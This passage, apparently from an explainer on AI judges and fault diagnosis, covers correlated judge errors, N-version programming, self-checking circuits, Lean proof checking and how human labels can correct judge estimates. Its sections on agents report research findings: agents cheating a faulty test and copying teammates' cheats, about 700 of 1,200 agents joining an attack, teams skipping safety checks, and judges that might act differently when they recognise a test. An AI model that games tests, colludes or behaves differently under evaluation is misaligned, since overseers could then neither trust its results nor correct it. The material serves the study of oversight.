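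A model that gives the same answer to everything always scores 0, because the first new question produces a match. Random guessing also averages 0 on yes-or-no questions. If "yes" and "no" are equally common, a model that is always right needs two new questions on average, so it scores 1. A model that is always wrong also scores 1, because its answers carry as much information about the questions.

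## When AI testers make the same mistakes

If five judges are each wrong 10 per cent of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is wrong in 0.86 per cent of cases, as calculated earlier. But AI judges learn from much of the same text, so some of their errors may have the same cause. Suppose that half of each judge's errors come from one common blind spot:

- The blind spot affects 5 per cent of cases, and all five judges get these wrong.
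- In the other 95 per cent, each judge errs independently with probability 0.05 / 0.95, or about 5.3 per cent, which keeps its overall error rate at 10 per cent. At least three of the five are then wrong about 0.13 per cent of the time.
- The majority is therefore wrong in 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.0013 = 0.051, or 5.1 per cent, of cases.

Each judge is as accurate as before, but the majority is wrong six times as often. The table shows the same calculation for other proportions of shared errors.

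| Share of each judge's errors with a common cause | Majority of five wrong | Majority of nine wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.86% | 0.09% |
| A tenth | 1.6% | 1.1% |
| A quarter | 2.9% | 2.5% |
| Half | 5.1% | 5.0% |
| All | 10% | 10% |

Going from five judges to nine cuts the risk by a factor of nearly ten if errors are independent, but hardly changes it if half the errors have a common cause. Adding more judges can't bring the risk below 5 per cent, because the blind spot affects that share of cases.

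Unanimous verdicts also become much less reliable. When five independent judges agree on a yes-or-no question, they are wrong about once in 59,000 verdicts. When the judges have the shared blind spot, about 6.5 per cent of their unanimous verdicts are wrong.

For a collector, the blind spot makes all five units faulty at once, so any limit on the number of faults fails.

### Programs that fail on the same inputs

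Software engineers faced this problem long before AI judges existed. In *N-version programming*, separate programmers write N programs from the same specification, and a vote among the programs' outputs determines each result. The expected gain in reliability depends on the programs failing independently. Knight and Leveson (1986) tested this assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*.

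Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a program for a simple anti-missile system, which had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. They were told not to discuss the work with one another. Each program had to pass a different set of 200 random tests, so that the tests wouldn't remove the same faults from all of them. Knight and Leveson then ran the programs on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a program that had already passed several million tests.

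Six of the students' programs never failed, and even the worst was right on 99 per cent of the inputs. But on 1,255 inputs, two or more programs failed together, and on two of those inputs, eight did. If the failures had been independent, the expected number of inputs with shared failures would have been about 127, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), a blog post that reviews the experiment. The difference is about 100 standard deviations, so chance can't explain it.

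About half of the faults occurred in more than one program, and students at both universities made the same mistakes. For example, four students compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which can give the wrong result in borderline cases because computers round numbers. Others handled only one of the two ways three points can lie on a line. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem are hard for everybody, or that ordinary testing removes individual slips but leaves shared misconceptions.

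Two programs that fail on the same input may give different wrong outputs. Each program had to produce 241 results for each input, and a single wrong result counted as a failure. A vote could therefore still reveal some of the joint failures.

Some supporters of N-version programming criticised the experiment. Knight and Leveson replied in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that the critics had described it inaccurately. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can establish that versions of extremely reliable software fail independently. If two programs each fail once in a million runs and their failures are independent, both will fail on the same run once in a trillion runs, which is too rare to check.

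*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents as the programmers. Agents from five vendors wrote 69 programs from the 1986 specification, and 48 of them passed the 200 acceptance tests. The table uses Shape of Code's figures for both experiments.

| Programmers and language | Programs tested | Joint failures expected if independent | Joint failures observed |
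|---|---|---|---|
| Students, Pascal | 27 | 127 | 1,255 |
| AI agents, Pascal | 13 | 6 | 426 |
| AI agents, Python | 18 | 57 | 424 |
| AI agents, Rust | 17 | 6 | 424 |

The agents' programs failed together on fewer inputs than the students' did, but in Pascal and Rust they failed together about 70 times as often as they would have if their failures were independent. All of the programs ran on the same million inputs, and the nearly equal counts of shared failures suggest that a few hundred of these inputs caused failures in every language.

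### How many votes nine judges are worth

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured how much AI judges' errors overlap. The nine judges came from seven model families and included OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the main test, each judge read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had already labelled each pair, and their most common label counted as the correct answer.

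Kohli scored each verdict 1 if it was wrong and 0 if it was right, then calculated the correlation between the scores of each pair of judges. A correlation of 0 means one judge's errors don't help predict the other's, and a correlation of 1 means both are wrong on exactly the same items. The average over all 36 pairs was 0.391.

This figure determines the panel's *effective number of votes*, the number of independent judges that would provide as much information. Suppose k judges have the same error rate and an average correlation of φ, and let v be the variance of one judge's errors. The variance of the panel's average error is then v(1 + (k − 1)φ) / k. For m independent judges, it would be v / m. The two are equal when

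m = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, this gives 9 / 4.13 = 2.18 votes. As k grows, the result approaches 1/φ, so any number of judges with this correlation would be worth less than 2.6 votes. In the earlier example of five judges with a blind spot, the correlation is 0.47 and the panel is worth 1.7 votes.

The majority vote of the nine judges was right on 72.0 per cent of the items. To estimate how well independent judges would have done, Kohli simulated nine with the same individual error patterns, and their majority vote was right about 94 per cent of the time. Some items are hard for everybody, so the simulated judges made more errors on items where the human labels varied more. Differences in difficulty explained only 6.8 per cent of the gap, or 13.5 per cent with a finer measure of difficulty.

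All nine judges gave the same label to 319 items, and they were right on 90.9 per cent of these. Independent judges would have been right on more than 99.9 per cent. All nine were wrong on 51 items, compared with less than one expected if they were independent. On 29 of those 51, they chose the same wrong label.

Kohli repeated the measurement on three other sets of 1,000 items. The second set contained sentence pairs from another source, the third contained questions about which of two hypotheses was more plausible, and the fourth contained questions about which of two AI answers was better.

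| Task | Effective votes | Panel right | Best judge right | Expected if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs, main test | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| Sentence pairs, other source | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| More plausible hypothesis | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| Better of two answers | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

The best single judge roughly matched the panel in the main test and clearly beat it in the other three. But without an answer key, nobody would have known which judge was best. A user who picked one at random in the main test would have got 67.5 per cent on average, so the panel still had some value.

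More sophisticated ways of combining the votes made little difference. Dawid and Skene's method did slightly worse than a simple majority in the main test, and none of the reliable methods closed more than 11 per cent of the gap in any test. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.456 and lowered the panel's accuracy to 69.2 per cent.

In the sentence tests, the most common human label isn't always the only reasonable one, so if all the models prefer a different but defensible reading, the method counts this as a shared error. But the correlation was also high when the judges compared AI answers, a task with fixed correct answers. People's errors overlap too, so ten human labels were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 votes. That comparison favours people, since the correct answers came from them.

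### A panel that beat its best member

*SynthAVE* (Scarinci, Negri and colleagues, 2026) used 21 judges, made up of seven models with three different prompts each, to check whether 12,726 product descriptions for an online shop supported a stated property, such as a colour or a material. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.36, which makes the panel worth about 2.6 independent votes. Yet the majority was right on 95.2 per cent of the items, compared with 92.1 per cent for the best single judge.

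However, many of the reference labels depended on the panel. A program generated each description to fit an intended label. Scarinci and colleagues accepted that label without human review if the panel's majority matched it, which it did for 88.9 per cent of the items. An expert checked 400 of these items and rejected 3 per cent of the labels. Allowing for such errors lowers the panel's accuracy by about two points, to roughly 93 per cent. The best judge's accuracy would fall by no more than that, and probably by less, because it may have been right in some cases where the majority was wrong. The panel's real lead is therefore probably smaller than three points.

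Even so, a panel worth only two or three votes can evidently beat its best member. The effective number measures how much the errors overlap on average, but a vote's result also depends on which judges are wrong on which items.

Asking one model several times adds very little. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) collected repeated votes from the same model, with some randomness in its output. On one dataset, the error correlation between these votes was 0.94 to 0.97 for Qwen3 models and 0.66 to 0.71 for MiniMax models. By Kohli's formula, five such votes are worth between 1.02 and 1.37 independent votes. Predictions that assumed independent votes missed the actual accuracy by a median of 7.8 percentage points, and accounting for the correlation reduced this to 0.8. Panels of different models also did worse than they would have if their errors were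 independent.

### Judges that prefer models like themselves

The judges in these studies all graded the same items. In mutual testing they would also grade one another, and a judge may be more lenient towards a model that resembles it. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measure the resemblance between two models by comparing how often they agree with how often independent models of the same accuracy would:

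κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two models each answer 90 per cent of yes-or-no questions correctly. If their mistakes were independent, both would be right on 81 per cent and both wrong on 1 per cent, so they would agree on 82 per cent. If they actually agree on 91 per cent, κ is 0.09 / 0.18 = 0.5. The full measure also uses the probabilities that the models assign to each answer, and counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement.

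Goel and colleagues had nine models mark other models' answers to difficult questions without an answer key. One of the nine, Qwen2.5-72B, accepted 71 per cent of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model from the same family, and 67 per cent of those from Llama-3.1-70B. But Llama-3.1-70B was more accurate on a multiple-choice version of the questions, getting 51 per cent right compared with 41 per cent for Qwen2.5-7B.

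All nine judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes were more like their own, including models from other families. This is partly because accurate models resemble accurate judges, but similarity and score still had a correlation of 0.35 to 0.65 after Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy.

Suppose three of five judges have the same fault and the other two are sound. If the three tend to pass one another and fail the sound judges, their reports may match the pattern described earlier that leads a collector to classify the sound judges as faulty. Three faulty judges reporting at random would produce that pattern once in 4,096 rounds. A preference for similar models makes it much more likely, even without any intent to deceive.

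Goel and colleagues also found that models' mistakes overlap more as the models become more accurate. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in the same group. Harder questions explained little of the increase in overlap. The trend is worrying because people rely more on AI judges as models' mistakes become harder to spot.

Those 130 models are now old. Kohli and, separately, Yang and colleagues tested panels that included later models, such as Claude Sonnet 4.5 and MiniMax-M2.7, and the panels' errors were still strongly correlated. But neither study compared successive generations in the same way or covered the strongest models of late 2026, so it is uncertain whether errors are still converging.

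### Faults that spread from agent to agent

Models can also pick up faults from one another while they work. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave AI agents programming problems with one faulty test that correct code always failed. Vaid instructed the agents not to write code just to pass particular tests, and to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. Most of the agents ran on OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna. When working alone, 7 per cent of them cheated.

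Other agents worked in teams and could open a file of their teammates' earlier code. An automatic check marked code as accepted if it passed the visible tests, including the faulty one. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94 per cent cheated, compared with 4 per cent of those that saw only honest work.

Under these conditions, the number of faults can exceed the assumed limit very quickly. Suppose five agents each have a 7 per cent chance of cheating unprompted. If they act independently, the chance that three or more cheat is 0.3 per cent, but the chance that at least one cheats is 30 per cent. If the check accepts that agent's code and the others see it, most of them will probably cheat in the next round, which makes a cheating majority about a hundred times as likely.

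Detecting the cheat doesn't necessarily stop it from spreading. In one experiment, an AI reviewer read the code and approved only one of 172 cheats. Yet of the 172 agents that then saw the cheat, nearly always labeled as rejected, 59 cheated too. The classical theory doesn't allow for this, because it assumes that a test result informs the collector without changing the other units. Vaid suggests testing whether removing rejected cheats from the shared file stops the spread.

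Warnings worked best when they came early. When a teammate posted a warning about the faulty test before the cheat had a label, 20 per cent of agents cheated, compared with 82 per cent when the same warning came after the check had accepted the cheat.

Vaid also set up 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw unlabelled code from six neighbours. One agent in each network had orders to cheat in every round, and 64 others always submitted honest code. When the honest agents stayed silent, the share of the remaining agents that cheated rose from 11 per cent to 30 per cent over three rounds. When they posted warnings, the share was 12 per cent after three rounds. Across all the networks, 44 per cent of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of those without one.

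The effect didn't always last. When the agents in the networks moved on to a second problem, none of them cheated. But in another experiment, where agents continued with a new problem in the same conversation, 70 per cent cheated again if they had seen an accepted cheat, compared with 32 per cent if they hadn't.

Faulty agents have also been the majority outside such experiments. METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, found that about 700 of some 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had joined an attack (*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). The basic model can handle at most 599 faulty units out of 1,200, even if every unit tests every other.

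### Agents that leave the checking to others

A team may also fail because nobody runs the important test. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared a single agent with a team of one manager and eight programmers, all running on the same Claude model. The task was to write a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95 per cent of sepsis cases and keep the average cost per patient to $1,000 or less, but no program could do both.

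The teams' programs caught a smaller share of cases than a single agent's program did. The gap was 59 percentage points for Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, about 35 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, and only 1 to 5 points for the two least capable models. How a model behaves on its own is therefore a poor guide to how a team of copies will behave.

Teams were less likely to run the finished program on real data, to notice that it missed sick patients, and to try to fix the problem when they did notice. Statistically, these three differences accounted for 84 per cent of the gap. But another Claude model produced the evidence for them by reading the agents' transcripts and recording what the agents had done. It could have misread some transcripts in ways that an outside reader would not.

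Peer review didn't reliably help. Srinivasan and colleagues tried giving each programmer a separate reviewer, having the programmers review one another, and having the manager review everything. They also tried telling the reviewers to check the safety of the whole system. The most reliable remedy was to give the team a written safety specification and put one agent in charge of safety, with authority to change any part of the program.

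In a second task, building a news recommender, the gap was 3 to 17 points, and missing checks explained it less well. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap in this task but the largest in the sepsis task.

These results suggest that counting the agents that could have tested something isn't enough. In the classical theory, the collector knows which tests took place. But in a team like this, each agent may assume that another has checked the whole program, and someone who sees no complaints may mistake missing tests for good results.

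### What a mix of models can restore

Using different models protects a panel only against faults that affect a minority of its judges. In the opening example, if two of the five judges have the blind spot, the majority is wrong in 1.8 per cent of cases. If three have it, the majority is wrong in 5.3 per cent, slightly more often than when all five do. The three outvote the other two whenever the blind spot matters, and in other cases the panel makes more independent errors than it would if all five shared the blind spot.

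It is harder to predict which models will have different blind spots, and the evidence on model families seems contradictory at first. Scarinci and colleagues found that the average error correlation between judges was 0.53 within the same family and 0.34 across families. Three models with one prompt each were right 91.8 per cent of the time on average, compared with 89.9 per cent for one model with three prompts. In Kohli's main test, however, the gap was smaller, with a correlation of about 0.44 within families and 0.39 across them.

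In Scarinci and colleagues' study, judges from the same family are a single model with different prompts, while in Kohli's they are different models from the same company, such as GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. Together, the results suggest that changing the model helps more than changing the prompt, but that a model from another company isn't necessarily much better than a second model from the same company.

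In Kohli's main test, the three pairs of judges with the most similar errors each combined judges from two different companies. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest correlation, 0.60. A panel with only the best judge from each of the seven families was worth 1.93 votes, less than the full panel of nine. Removing Gemini 2.5 Pro from the full panel raised its accuracy by 1.3 percentage points.

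Even the correlation of 0.34 between Scarinci and colleagues' model families would limit a panel of any size to the equivalent of about 2.9 independent votes. Lowering the correlation helps more than adding judges. If Kohli's nine judges had a correlation of 0.20 instead of 0.39, they would be equivalent to 3.5 independent votes, more than any number of judges could provide at 0.39.

A mix of models may be more useful against faults that spread. In Vaid's experiments, every OpenAI model became more likely to cheat after seeing an accepted cheat, but Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. A team with one such agent would get early warnings from it. But relying on a brand for this would be risky. Vaid notes that in a study by Hu and colleagues, an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did.

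Models that disagree a lot don't necessarily have independent errors either. Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, asked six AI judges whether another model's responses were safe. On questions such as requests for financial advice, Claude Haiku 4.5 called most responses unsafe, on the grounds that an AI model shouldn't give such advice. The other judges called most of them safe. This looks more like a difference in standards than random errors, and a majority vote would adopt the more common standard.

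Checking whether two judges' errors are independent requires some knowledge of the correct answers. Suppose the judges agree on 82 per cent of yes-or-no questions. If each is 90 per cent accurate, independent errors would produce exactly that much agreement. If each is 70 per cent accurate, independent errors would produce only 58 per cent agreement, and the correlation between their errors is 0.57. The verdicts alone can't show which case applies.

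## What a trusted component or a few known answers add

When the test results fit two explanations equally well, a single *anchor* can be enough to decide between them. An anchor is a unit, a check or a set of answers that we have reason to trust independently of the mutual tests.

### One known sound unit among five

In an earlier example, the faulty units A, B and C approved one another and outvoted the sound units D and E. Three fault sets fit those results: {D, E}, {A, B, C} and all five units. A collector that assumed at most two faults wrongly chose {D, E}.

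Suppose the collector knows that D is sound, perhaps because an engineer has examined it separately. This rules out both sets that contain D and leaves only {A, B, C}. The collector no longer needs a limit on the number of faults, because D's four reports are enough for the whole diagnosis and would be even if D were the only sound unit.

The anchor doesn't have to test every unit itself, because the collector can follow chains of approvals outwards from the anchor, as it does from a large approval group. If D tests only E, E tests A and B, and B tests C, the collector can classify every unit except C, whose only tester, B, is faulty.

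In a poorly connected network, these chains are short. In the earlier ring of a million units, where every thousandth unit was faulty, one anchor would show that the 999 units in its stretch are reliable and that the unit just beyond each end is faulty. It would reveal nothing about the other stretches.

An imperfect anchor can also help. Suppose that faulty units always collude as A, B and C did, and that every unit except D is faulty 10 per cent of the time. If A, B and C oppose D and E, then A, B and C are as likely to be the faulty units as D and E when D is faulty 1.2 per cent of the time. If D is more reliable than that, the collector should side with the minority. If D is faulty only 0.1 per cent of the time, the minority is right in 92.5 per cent of such splits, compared with 10 per cent when all five units are equally reliable.

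### The hard core of a computer

Designers of early fault-tolerant computers had to assume that some part of the machine worked, and they called that part the *hard core*. Algirdas Avižienis built one such computer, STAR, at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory for long space missions. A spacecraft near Neptune can't wait for instructions, because its radio signals take four hours to reach Earth. According to Time's *A Star Is Born*, STAR had ten separate units, including some spares and a Test And Repair Processor.

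The rest of such a machine depends on the unit that decides what to replace. If several copies of that unit vote, the hard core is the circuit that counts the votes. Engineers can make this circuit very small, as Butler and Rosen proposed, but they can't remove it.

### A checker that reveals its own faults

Engineers can also design the checker so that its own faults show up in its output. The standard example uses a *two-rail code*, which carries each bit on two wires with opposite values, so 10 and 01 are valid and 00 and 11 indicate an error. To compare two processors, they pair each output bit of one with the inverted output bit of the other. If the processors agree, every pair is valid.

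The basic checker takes two pairs of wires, (a, a′) and (b, b′), and produces one pair. Itoh and Nakamichi build it from a layer of AND gates followed by a layer of OR gates. The usual arrangement works as follows:

1. Four AND gates have the inputs a and b, a′ and b′, a and b′, and a′ and b. If both pairs are valid, exactly one gate outputs 1.
2. The first output wire is 1 if either of the first two gates outputs 1. The second output wire is 1 if either of the last two does.

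| First pair | Second pair | Output | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 10 | Valid |
| 01 | 01 | 10 | Valid |
| 10 | 01 | 01 | Valid |
| 01 | 10 | 01 | Valid |
| 00 | 10 or 01 | 00 | Error |
| 11 | 10 or 01 | 11 | Error |

Suppose the checker is faulty, and its gate for a and b always outputs 0. When both input pairs are 10, no gate outputs 1, so the result is 00 instead of 10. If the same gate always outputs 1, the first output wire is always 1, and any input that should give 01 gives 11. Itoh and Nakamichi note that four test patterns are enough to detect any fault in this circuit. The four valid inputs serve as these patterns, so the checker tests itself during normal work.

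A checker with a single output wire, where 0 means "no error", would lack this protection. If the wire were stuck at 0, the checker would never report an error, and nobody could distinguish this fault from a long run without errors.

Kavousianos (2000) names three properties that make a checker *totally self-checking*:

- **Self-testing:** every fault produces an invalid output for at least one valid input.
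- **Fault-secure:** a fault never turns a valid input into a wrong output that looks valid.
- **Code disjoint:** a working checker turns valid inputs into valid outputs and invalid inputs into invalid ones.

These properties apply only to the faults that the designer considered, such as a single stuck wire, and not to a mistake in the design. The checker must also receive all four valid inputs. If one never occurs, a fault can stay hidden until a second fault occurs. *High Speed and Highly Testable Parallel Two-Rail Code Checker* (Omaña, Rossi and Metra) reduces this problem with a design that needs only two different valid inputs to reveal its faults.

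AI reviewers have no equivalent of the invalid pair, because a wrong "pass" looks exactly like a right one. A team can partly make up for this by secretly adding programs with known bugs to the reviewer's work, so that it would soon catch a reviewer that passes everything.

### A small checker for a very long proof

In mathematics, a small program can check the work of a much more powerful but untrusted reasoner. Lean is a language for writing proofs in enough detail that a computer can check every step. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) explains that Lean relies on a small trusted component, the *kernel*, which must check every proof. Whoever writes a proof can be careless or dishonest without endangering the result, as long as the kernel rejects invalid steps.

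In November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof he had found with Claude of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. The Lean version has about 17 million lines in 175,187 files, and Alpöge says a full written version would be huge and unreadable. Yet Sutherland (2026) reports in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that one checker, con-leche, accepted the exported proof in 3 minutes and 15 seconds on a 64-thread run.

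The day after the release, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct. Mathlib is Lean's main library of mathematics. The certification rests on several checks, each for a different kind of error.

| Check | What it guards against |
|---|---|
| Experts had vetted Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis | A statement that means something else |
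| Dozens of people compiled the code and obtained the same proof file | A problem on one person's computer |
| Two independent tools compared the proved theorem with Mathlib's statement | A proof of a different theorem |
| Several checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted the proof | A bug in one checker |
| Two of those checkers come with a proof that they can't accept a false proof | A flaw in Lean's logic |
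| The checkers read an exported file that can't run as a program | Malicious code hidden in the proof |

Separate checks by Sutherland and by Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, also confirmed that the theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms, which rules out a hidden assumption.

Some of Sutherland's tests ended without a verdict. Older versions of two checkers declined to judge the proof because they didn't support one type of definition in it. Another checker reached its step limit on five files and accepted them once Sutherland raised the limit. The basic model of diagnosis allows only approvals and accusations, but a third result is useful in practice because it lets a checker decline instead of guessing.

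Claude helped to find the proof and wrote con-leche under Breitner's supervision, and Sutherland and Rubinstein both used Claude Code to run their checks. This much overlap would be a serious weakness in a panel of AI judges, but the verdict here doesn't depend on Claude's opinion. Other people wrote Lean's official kernel and nanoda, another checker that accepted the proof, and anyone can run the same programs on the published files.

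### Who checks the proof checker

Lean's kernel can have bugs too. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a well-known claim about sequences of whole numbers. The disproof was invalid, but the official kernel and a week-old version of nanoda both accepted it. In *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026), Lean's chief architect, Leonardo de Moura, explains that the two programs had unrelated bugs. The false proof contained an expression that the kernel never inspected and that the old nanoda wrongly accepted.

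Two checkers with independent bugs will rarely fail on the same proof by accident. But someone who knows both bugs can build one proof that exploits them together, so the usual calculation for independent errors doesn't apply to deliberate attacks. A third checker, lean4lean, shared the kernel's bug because its developer had copied that part of the kernel's design.

In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, Paulson (2026) questions whether independent checkers are worthwhile. He knew of no case in which one had caught an error that a proof assistant's kernel had missed. He compares storing full proofs for a second checker to towing a spare car that is also broken. Two days later, de Moura reported that an AI system specialised in cybersecurity had found several more mistakes in Lean's kernel, and that nanoda, an independent checker, caught all of them. This shows that a second checker can catch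 what the kernel misses, although nobody had yet used those mistakes to pass off a false proof.

Developers have since tried to rule out whole classes of bugs. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes con-leche as the first Lean checker written in Lean with a proof of its own consistency. That proof rules out programming mistakes in the checking algorithm, but not bugs in the compiler that turns con-leche into a working program, so Breitner also produced con-ron, a Rust version that uses a different compiler.

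Part of the regress remains, because the official kernel checked con-leche's consistency proof, which also assumes that set theory is consistent. But users now have to trust a few assumptions that many people have examined, instead of 17 million lines that almost nobody can read.

### Checking the right statement

A proof checker confirms that a proof establishes the stated theorem, not that the theorem is the one people care about. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) illustrates this with Fermat's Last Theorem. A short Lean version of the theorem, which states that no natural numbers solve aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ for n of at least 3, is false because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean still accepts it as a well-formed statement, although it can have no valid proof.

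The opposite mistake is more dangerous, because a statement weaker than intended can have a valid proof. OpenAI released Lean code with about 290 of its mathematics papers in October 2026. For around 38 of them, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI hadn't claimed that it did, but a reader who saw only that the code had passed Lean's checks could easily have assumed so.

The Riemann hypothesis was a favourable case because its statement takes only a few lines and was already in Mathlib. A recent computer-checked classification of finite simple groups relies on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Xena describes the existence of the proof as the best evidence that the statement is right, and its author hadn't met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the most intricate definitions. For most code review, nobody has written a complete formal statement of what the program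 should do, so a proof checker has nothing to check.

### Testing judges on questions with known answers

Where no formal check exists, people can work out the right answers to some questions and see how the judges do on them. Even a few known answers can reveal mistakes that the judges miss when they test one another. For example, the earlier panel of five judges shares a blind spot that affects 5 per cent of cases, and the judges will never catch one another's mistakes on those cases. But if a person finds the right answers to 59 randomly chosen cases, there is a 95 per cent chance that at least one falls in the blind spot.

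Known answers can also be used to choose between mirror-image estimates. In the earlier example of Dawid and Skene's method, the verdicts fitted both accuracies of 90, 80 and 70 per cent and accuracies of 10, 20 and 30 per cent. Suppose all three judges give the same answer to a question and a person confirms that it is right. The probability that all three are right is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.504 under the first estimate and 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.006 under the second, so this one known answer favours the first estimate by 84 to 1.

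The same idea works when most members of a large group are unreliable. Suppose 70 of 100 reviewers share a wrong standard and the other 30 apply the right one. A person who checks a few of the programs on which the two camps disagree will know which camp to believe. The number of checks depends on how many camps there are, not on how many reviewers. But if the unreliable reviewers also make errors of their own, the camps are harder to tell apart and the person has to check more programs.

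### Correcting for a judge's mistakes

People often use an AI judge to estimate how often another model fails. The judge's own errors distort the estimate, but known answers can correct it. Suppose the model's true failure rate is θ, the judge detects a share T of the failures, and it wrongly flags a share F of the good outputs. The judge then flags a share q of all outputs, where

q = F + (T − F)θ, and so θ = (q − F) / (T − F)

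If the judge flags 26 per cent of outputs, with T = 80 per cent and F = 20 per cent, the true failure rate is 10 per cent. But this correction is sensitive to errors in F. An estimate of F based on 100 good outputs checked by a person will typically be off by about four percentage points. An F of 16 per cent would imply a failure rate of nearly 16 per cent, and an F of 24 per cent would imply less than 4 per cent.

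*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) reduces this uncertainty by limiting how bad the judge can be. The method combines a small set of outputs that both people and the judge have labelled with a much larger set that only the judge has labelled. It estimates θ, T and F together, but keeps T and F within ranges calculated from the small set. For example, if the judge caught 16 of 20 known failures, T must lie between about 67 and 87 per cent. The ranges narrow as people label more outputs.

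Shen and colleagues tested the method on two real tasks, measuring how often a model misclassified toxic comments and how often a model gave unsafe answers. The method reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9 per cent compared with existing methods. A second version, which groups outputs by the judge's confidence and estimates separate error rates for each group, reduced it by up to about 30 per cent. The gains were largest when there were few human labels. In terms of the typical error, which is the square root of the mean squared error, these reductions are only about 5 and 16 per cent.

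The limits on the judge must also be right. Shen and colleagues prove that if a user fixes T and F at wrong values, the estimate of θ stays biased however much data they collect. When failures are rare, a mistake in F shifts the estimate more than an equal mistake in T does. At a failure rate of 10 per cent, the shift is nine times as large.

### How many human labels a judge can replace

Shen and colleagues' formulas also show how much human work a judge can save. Suppose the user has unlimited labels from the judge but must learn its error rates from the human labels. The share of human labels saved is then at most

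ρ² = (T − F)² θ(1 − θ) / (q(1 − q))

where ρ is the correlation between the judge's labels and the correct ones. The table applies this to a model that fails 10 per cent of the time and would otherwise need 1,000 human labels.

| Judge | Judge's accuracy | Human labels saved | Human labels still needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 80% of failures, wrongly flags 20% of good outputs | 80% | 17% | 832 |
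| Catches 90% of failures, wrongly flags 5% of good outputs | 94.5% | 56% | 443 |

The model is right 90 per cent of the time, so the first judge is less accurate than the model and the second is more accurate. This fits a limit that Dorner and colleagues proved in 2025. As Kohli summarises it, if a judge is no more capable than the model it evaluates, no method of correcting the judge's errors can reduce the number of correct labels needed by more than half. The limit matters most for the strongest models, because there may be no better judge for them.

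The savings could be much larger if the user knew the judge's error rates exactly. But that knowledge would itself be an anchor, and the user would have to get it from a source such as human labels on an earlier, very similar task.

### Known answers that don't represent the real work

All these calculations assume that the questions with known answers resemble the rest of the judge's work. If a team tests its reviewer only on short programs, it learns little about how well the reviewer handles long ones. Past incidents are a useful source of known answers, but they leave out every kind of failure nobody has noticed yet.

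A judge might also behave differently if it can recognise a test. It could take more care over questions from a well-known benchmark, or it could have memorised the answers in training. Its measured error rates would then be lower than its error rates in ordinary work. A safer approach is to let the judge do its normal work first, then have people label a random sample of the cases it judged. The judge can't treat those cases differently, because they haven't been chosen when it judges them.

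### People disagree about the answers too

Researchers usually check AI judges against human labels, but people often disagree. He, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*, examined three sets of human ratings that researchers had used to evaluate AI judges of software. In one set, six people rated 400 commit messages, the short notes that programmers write to explain a change. They scored how well each message described the change and how well it explained the reason for it. All six gave the same score on the first measure for only 8.5 per cent of messages, and on the second for 21 per cent. On nearly half the messages, their scores differed by at least two points on a scale from 0 to 4.

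Nine students who rated the readability of code agreed even less, scoring 0.23 on a scale where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. Kohli's answer key for sentence pairs is similarly weak on some items, where the 100 human labels split almost evenly among the three possible answers.

Even a few wrong labels can make a good judge look bad. Suppose 100 of 1,000 outputs are failures, and people mislabel 5 per cent of the failures and 5 per cent of the good outputs. They will label 140 outputs as failures, but 45 of these are good. A perfect judge would flag only 95 of the 140, so it would appear to catch 68 per cent of failures.

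Researchers usually combine several people's ratings into one score and treat it as correct. He et al. point out that this makes comparisons between judges and people unfair. The combined score smooths out individual differences, so a judge may agree with it more closely than two people agree with each other. They therefore compared each person with the combined score of the others. By this standard, the best judges from the three original studies all did worse than people overall. Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 did not consistently improve on those judges.

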